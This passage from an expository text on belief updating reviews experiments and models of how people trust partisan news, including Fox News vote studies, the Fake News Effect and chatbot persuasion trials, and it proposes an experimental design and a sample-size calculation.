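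In half of the sessions, with 158 subjects, Charness and colleagues also assigned advisers instead of letting people choose, to separate errors in choosing a source from errors in using its reports. Subjects who always chose the like-minded adviser achieved 41 per cent of the possible improvement in their guesses, and would have achieved 77 per cent with the better adviser. Their choice of adviser therefore caused about three fifths of the shortfall, and their use of the reports caused the rest.

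These subjects also made worse use of any adviser's reports than the other groups did, so selective exposure and poor updating occurred in the same people. A simulation that assigns the two traits independently will instead spread them evenly across the town.

### Trusting news that suits one's politics

When people trust news that agrees with them, they may be updating correctly. A Bayesian who thinks crime is rising has good reason to trust a station that reports a rise, as Gentzkow and Shapiro showed. Thaler (2020) designed the experiment in *The Fake News Effect* to remove this reason.

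In June 2018, Thaler asked people in the United States factual questions with numerical answers, such as what the murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each person gave a figure that they thought the answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then read a message saying that the answer was either above their figure or below it. The message came from one of two sources, chosen at random: "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Subjects estimated the probability that the message came from True News, and accurate estimates improved their chance of a bonus.

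A Bayesian should learn nothing about the source from the message. She thought "above" and "below" were equally likely to be true, so each source was equally likely to send either one.

Of the 1,300 people who finished, 987 passed attention and comprehension checks. Those who preferred one party thought that a message favouring that party's position was 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than a message opposing it. The difference was larger among stronger partisans and statistically significant for eight of the nine political topics. Ratings of messages on neutral topics fell in between. A second experiment a year later gave the same main results.

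On the political topics, subjects also trusted Fake News more than True News, by 6.0 points. If a subject's guess was too high, Fake News always said the answer was even higher, and if the guess was too low, it said the answer was even lower. Thaler argues that many of these errors came from past motivated reasoning, so the false messages were also the ones people preferred to believe.

In Thaler's model, the log-odds that a person gives to the source being truthful include a term for what she wants to believe. If ratings were centred on 50 per cent, a 9.1-point difference would mean that a welcome message adds about 0.18 to the log-odds and an unwelcome one subtracts about 0.18. Since True News is always right and Fake News is always wrong, distrusting an unwelcome message means believing its opposite. Either message would therefore move the log-odds of a subject's belief about the answer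 by about 0.18 towards her party's side.

If this shift recurred with every bulletin, a year of listening would add about 67 to the log-odds of the party's answer, whatever the station reported. But each subject saw only one message per question, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shift recurs. The sources were also anonymous, so they had no reputation that could outweigh people's preferences. A cautious modeller would add the 0.18 shift once per question, then test how the results change if it recurs.

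### Doubting what an experimenter says

In many laboratory tasks, the experimenter tells people exactly how accurate a source is, but they may not fully believe the experimenter. In an experiment by Hu (2026), which Noor and Yang cite, 95 per cent of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident in what they were told about how the information was produced.

Incomplete trust may also help explain Saeed's finding that equally strong evidence changes opinions less when it is rarer. Saeed (2026), in *Decomposing Belief Updating*, registered a plan for 800 participants, in four groups of 200. In each round, a computer randomly picks one of two bags with different proportions of coloured balls and draws a small sample from it. Participants judge which bag the sample came from. The groups differ in whether participants report the likelihood of the sample, the probability of each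 bag, or both. One group sees the correct likelihoods before answering.

Difficulty with the arithmetic could also explain the finding. Larger samples tend to be rarer, and their likelihoods are harder to work out, so even someone who trusts the experimenter might react too little. That difficulty can't explain any underreaction that remains in the group that sees the correct likelihoods.

In *How much do we learn?*, Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) measured the kind of misreading that Rabin and Schrag describe. Their subjects behaved as if they misread 19 per cent of the signals that contradicted their prior opinions, and also underreacted to evidence in general.

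In Rabin and Schrag's model, someone who misreads 19 per cent of contrary signals can remain wrong forever only if the signals are right less than about 62 per cent of the time. This much misreading would not stop the town's station, which reports a rise on nine mornings out of ten, from persuading a sceptic, because she would still hear a rise on 73 per cent of mornings. The comparison assumes that people misread news about as often as laboratory signals, although they may care much more about the news.

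These experiments provide little evidence about how people respond to a year of bulletins. As the economist Sarnoff notes, in most experiments on belief updating, people receive one signal and then give one answer. The models' predictions differ most after many reports, a case researchers have studied much less.

### Fox News and the vote

Field studies can cover years of exposure, but they usually measure votes rather than beliefs. A voter whose confidence in the Republican candidate rises from 49 to 51 per cent may change sides, while one who moves from 10 to 40 per cent does not. Election results therefore depend both on how far the source moved people and on how many of them were close to changing their vote.

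Economists often report a persuasion rate, the share of people who changed their vote among those whom the source reached and who would otherwise have voted differently:

$$\text{persuasion rate}=\frac{\text{change in vote share}}{\text{change in share of people exposed}\times\text{share who would have voted otherwise}}$$

Suppose a new channel raises a party's vote by 0.5 percentage points in a town where half the people would otherwise have voted against that party. The persuasion rate is 10 per cent if 10 per cent of the town watches the channel, but 25 per cent if only 4 per cent watch.

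DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, studied how the gradual spread of Fox News, a conservative American cable channel that began broadcasting in 1996, affected voting. By the 2000 presidential election, about a fifth of the more than 9,000 towns in their data could receive it. They found that the channel's arrival raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, and they estimated that it had persuaded between 3 and 28 per cent of its non-Republican viewers. The second range is wide mainly because the estimate depends on who counts as a viewer.

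Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, measured viewing more precisely using Fox's channel number in local cable line-ups. People watch a channel more if it has a low number, and cable companies seemed to have assigned the numbers for reasons unrelated to local politics. Where a lower number led people to watch Fox for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 percentage points.

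They also fitted a model in which people choose channels they agree with and the channels then change their opinions. In their simulations, removing Fox News would have lowered the Republican presidential vote by 0.46 points in 2000 and by 6.34 points in 2008. Over those years the channel gained viewers, but it also became more conservative. A modeller who used the increase to estimate how the effect of a constant slant accumulates would therefore exaggerate the effect of repetition.

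### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested what happens when loyal viewers of one channel watch another. According to the journalism magazine CJR (2022), they recruited roughly 800 regular Fox viewers, who reported watching 14 hours of the channel a week and 92 per cent of whom identified as Republican. Broockman and Kalla paid more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN, a rival channel with more liberal coverage, during September 2020, and regularly quizzed them on what they had seen. This group watched nearly six hours of CNN a week.

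Afterwards, they were about 5 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that people suffer from long Covid and about 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. So loyal viewers don't reject everything an opposing source reports, whereas agents in a model with a hard cut-off and widely separated opinions would. Some of the change may have come from facts that were new to them but didn't conflict with what they already thought.

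Broockman and Kalla blame what they call partisan coverage filtering, which Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, explains as networks choosing what to report based on whether it helps their side. As with the propagandist, the source does the filtering, not the audience. If Fox viewers had fully corrected for what the channel left out, they would have learned less from CNN.

The effects did not last. Broockman told The College Fix that participants went back to Fox, and to their earlier political beliefs, once the payments stopped. Either forgetting or renewed exposure to Fox's reports could explain this. Distinguishing the two would have required another randomly chosen group that watched neither channel afterwards.

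It is also unclear how much of the initial change came from watching CNN and how much from watching less Fox. According to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, Broockman and Kalla did not tell the paid group to stop watching Fox. A model of the experiment therefore needs measurements of how much each viewer watched both channels.

Outside an experiment, such viewers rarely see the other side. Broockman, quoted by PolitiFact, says partisan media is powerful partly because "its consumers don't want to watch alternatives". Viewers who were paid to watch CNN did respond to it, but without payment they chose not to watch it. A model in which agents only discount contrary reports would leave out this avoidance.

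### Chatbots with an assigned side

A chatbot assigned a political side by its operator is a fixed-view source that can also answer objections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had voters talk to a chatbot that argued for one candidate in a national election. Among more than 2,300 Americans in 2024, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposing voters moved about 10 points. The American effects may have been smaller because voters there had already heard most of the arguments about Trump.

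In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the persuasive effect remained a month later. In Glaze and colleagues' model of a changing world, an agent who expects the right answer to switch with probability $h$ each day loses a share $2h$ of any effect on her belief every day. To match those figures, $h$ would have to be about 1.5 per cent, or one expected switch about every two months. Few people can think that the right answer on a policy issue changes that often, so forgetting and later contrary messages are more likely causes of the decay. A modeller could still use the measured rate of decay, but should not treat it as a belief about how often the right answer changes.

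### Estimating trust

A common way to fit updating data, which Thaler uses to compare several kinds of bias, gives separate weights to the prior and the evidence:

$$\text{new log-odds}=\alpha\times\text{old log-odds}+\gamma\times\ell$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood ratio of the report, calculated from the source's stated accuracy. A fully trusting Bayesian has $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ equal to 1. A person with $\alpha$ above 1 exaggerates her prior opinion, and a person with $\gamma$ below 1 underreacts to the report.

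People with the same low $\gamma$ may underreact for different reasons. The listener in the earlier example gives equal weight to the station's stated figures of 80 and 20 per cent and to the possibility that it reports a rise every morning. When it reports a rise, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 instead of 4, so her $\gamma$ is 0.29. Someone who trusts the station but gives all evidence too little weight could have the same $\gamma$.

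The rare crime alert from the same example has the same $\ell$, so it can distinguish the two. The filter would again multiply the odds by 1.5, but the suspicious listener's odds would rise by a factor of only 1.06.

A listener's reactions to a report of a rise and to a quiet bulletin also reveal how much she trusts the station, if she thinks a dishonest one would ignore the facts. Let $w$ be her trust in the stated account and $c$ the probability that a dishonest station would report a rise. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the stated probabilities of such a report if crime is rising and if it is not. If the report multiplies her odds by $R$, Noor and Yang's mixture gives

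$$k=\frac{(1-w)c}{w}=\frac{p_1-Rp_0}{R-1}$$

Her reaction to a quiet bulletin, which multiplies her odds by $Q$, gives

$$k'=\frac{(1-w)(1-c)}{w}=\frac{(1-p_1)-Q(1-p_0)}{Q-1},\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+k+k'}$$

With $R$ at 1.5, $k$ is 1. If a quiet bulletin divides her odds by 4, as the stated account implies, then $k'$ is 0, her trust is 50 per cent, and she suspects that a dishonest station would always report a rise. If a quiet bulletin divides her odds by only 1.5, then $k'$ is 1, her trust is 33 per cent, and she thinks a dishonest station would toss a coin to decide what to report. Both listeners would respond in the same way to a report of a rise, so those responses alone could not distinguish them.

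The formula assumes that people average the possible accounts of a source. Aina and Schneider (2025) found that the most common rule in their experiments was to give full weight to whichever account fitted the data best. Suppose a listener who follows this rule starts with a 20 per cent belief that crime is rising and considers the two accounts above. A report of a rise fits the always-reports-a-rise account better, so she ignores the report and stays at 20 per cent. A bulletin that doesn't report a rise is possible only under the stated account, so it lowers her belief to 6 per cent. A single bulletin can therefore lower her belief that crime is rising but never raise it. A modeller should therefore fit both this rule and the averaging rule, and compare how well each predicts answers that were not used to fit them.

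### Estimating the strength of a filter

The best evidence that a listener filters reports through her own belief is how certain she becomes, because her final opinion could also result from uncertainty about the source's bias. In the earlier example, endless reports through a full-strength filter moved the leftist only from −0.75 to −0.67. A listener who started with the same belief and used no filter, but thought the source had an unknown bias with a standard deviation of 0.4, would also end at −0.67.

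The filtering listener and the doubting listener reach the same final opinion, but the standard deviation of the filtering listener's belief is 0.003 after ten reports, while the doubting listener's never falls below 0.097. An experimenter can't tell distrust from this kind of filtering by asking only for a best estimate, but can by also asking for a range.

To fit the filter strength $f$ in Sobkowicz's model, a researcher can simulate each person's sequence of reports for many values of $f$ and choose the value that best predicts both the estimates and the ranges. The fit should use several reports at once, because the effect of a weak filter grows as a person becomes more certain, and a value fitted to the first report alone would be very imprecise.

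People can also be confident in a prior for reasons unrelated to the source. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes confidence within a belief from confidence about which prior is right. In theory, the second kind should not affect the average Bayesian's answer, but subjects updated less when they had more of it. A researcher who fitted the model without measuring that confidence would wrongly attribute its effect to distrust or filtering.

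### Four explanations for a small effect

Suppose a survey finds that a month of bulletins, all reporting a rise in crime, added 2 percentage points to the average belief that crime is rising. The following explanations fit this result equally well. In all of them except low trust, listeners who update on a bulletin treat it as having a 60 per cent chance of being right.

| Explanation | Belief before | What happened | What else the data would show |
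|---|---|---|---|
| Little exposure | 30% | Only 3% of people heard the bulletins, and they believed them completely | A few people changed their minds and the rest did not |
| Low trust | 30% | Everyone heard them, but gave the station a 9% chance of being reliable and thought it would otherwise always report a rise | The whole change followed the first bulletin |
| Strong filtering | 30% | Everyone heard them, but gave each less than 1% of its proper weight | The change grew with each bulletin |
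| Saturation | 98% | Everyone heard and believed them, but could rise by only 2 points | Log-odds rose greatly, from about 4 to 16 |

A modeller who assumed low trust in all four cases would make poor predictions. Doubling the audience would double the effect if the cause were little exposure, whereas doubling the number of bulletins would change nothing if the cause were low trust.

It is often plausible that people have had little exposure to the news. In *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, Angelucci and Prat (2024) asked 15,000 people across 11 monthly surveys to tell a true political story from a fake one. Although the true stories were major news, only 47 per cent of participants confidently chose them. Another 3 per cent confidently chose the fake story, and the rest were uncertain. Many people may not have taken in the news.

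Saturation can also affect the comparison group. If everyone in a study has listened to a station for years, those who hear an extra month of it may differ little from those who don't, even if the station originally changed all their opinions. DellaVigna and Kaplan reduced this problem by studying a new channel, and Broockman and Kalla by showing people a channel they rarely watched.

### A design that tells them apart

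An experiment with the following steps could distinguish these explanations.

1. Before anyone hears a report, ask each person for a best estimate, a range, and how often they think the station would report a rise if crime were rising and if it were not.
2. Randomly vary the source's name, the content of the reports and their number, for example 0, 1, 5 or 30. Include some reports that go against the source's known slant.
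3. After each report, ask what it claimed, and then ask for a new estimate and range.
4. Let one randomly chosen group pick its own source, and assign sources to everyone else.
5. When the reports stop, randomly decide who may return to their usual news and who must avoid it for a month. Then survey everyone again.

The second step tests whether people distrust the source or filter claims by their content. If they respond differently to the same words under another name, their opinion of the source matters. If they reject the claim equally strongly under every name, it is more likely that they reject it because it conflicts with what they already believe. Listeners may also use the name to guess whether a report suits their side, so the experiment needs an unfamiliar source with a published record of accuracy as well as the partisan ones.

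Asking people what a report claimed identifies those who misread it or weren't paying attention, though people who remember a report correctly may still discount it. Comparing chosen sources with assigned ones measures selective exposure, as it did for Charness and colleagues. Asking so many questions could make people more careful, so another group should answer questions only at the beginning and the end.

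Such an experiment would need to be large. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 2-point effect with 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level takes about 2,450 people in each of two groups. If people's first and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answers reduces this to about 880 per group, or roughly 1,800 in total. Showing why a source changes opinions usually takes a larger study than showing that it does. For example, detecting a 2-point difference in the effect between two sources would take about four times as many people, or 7,100 in total.
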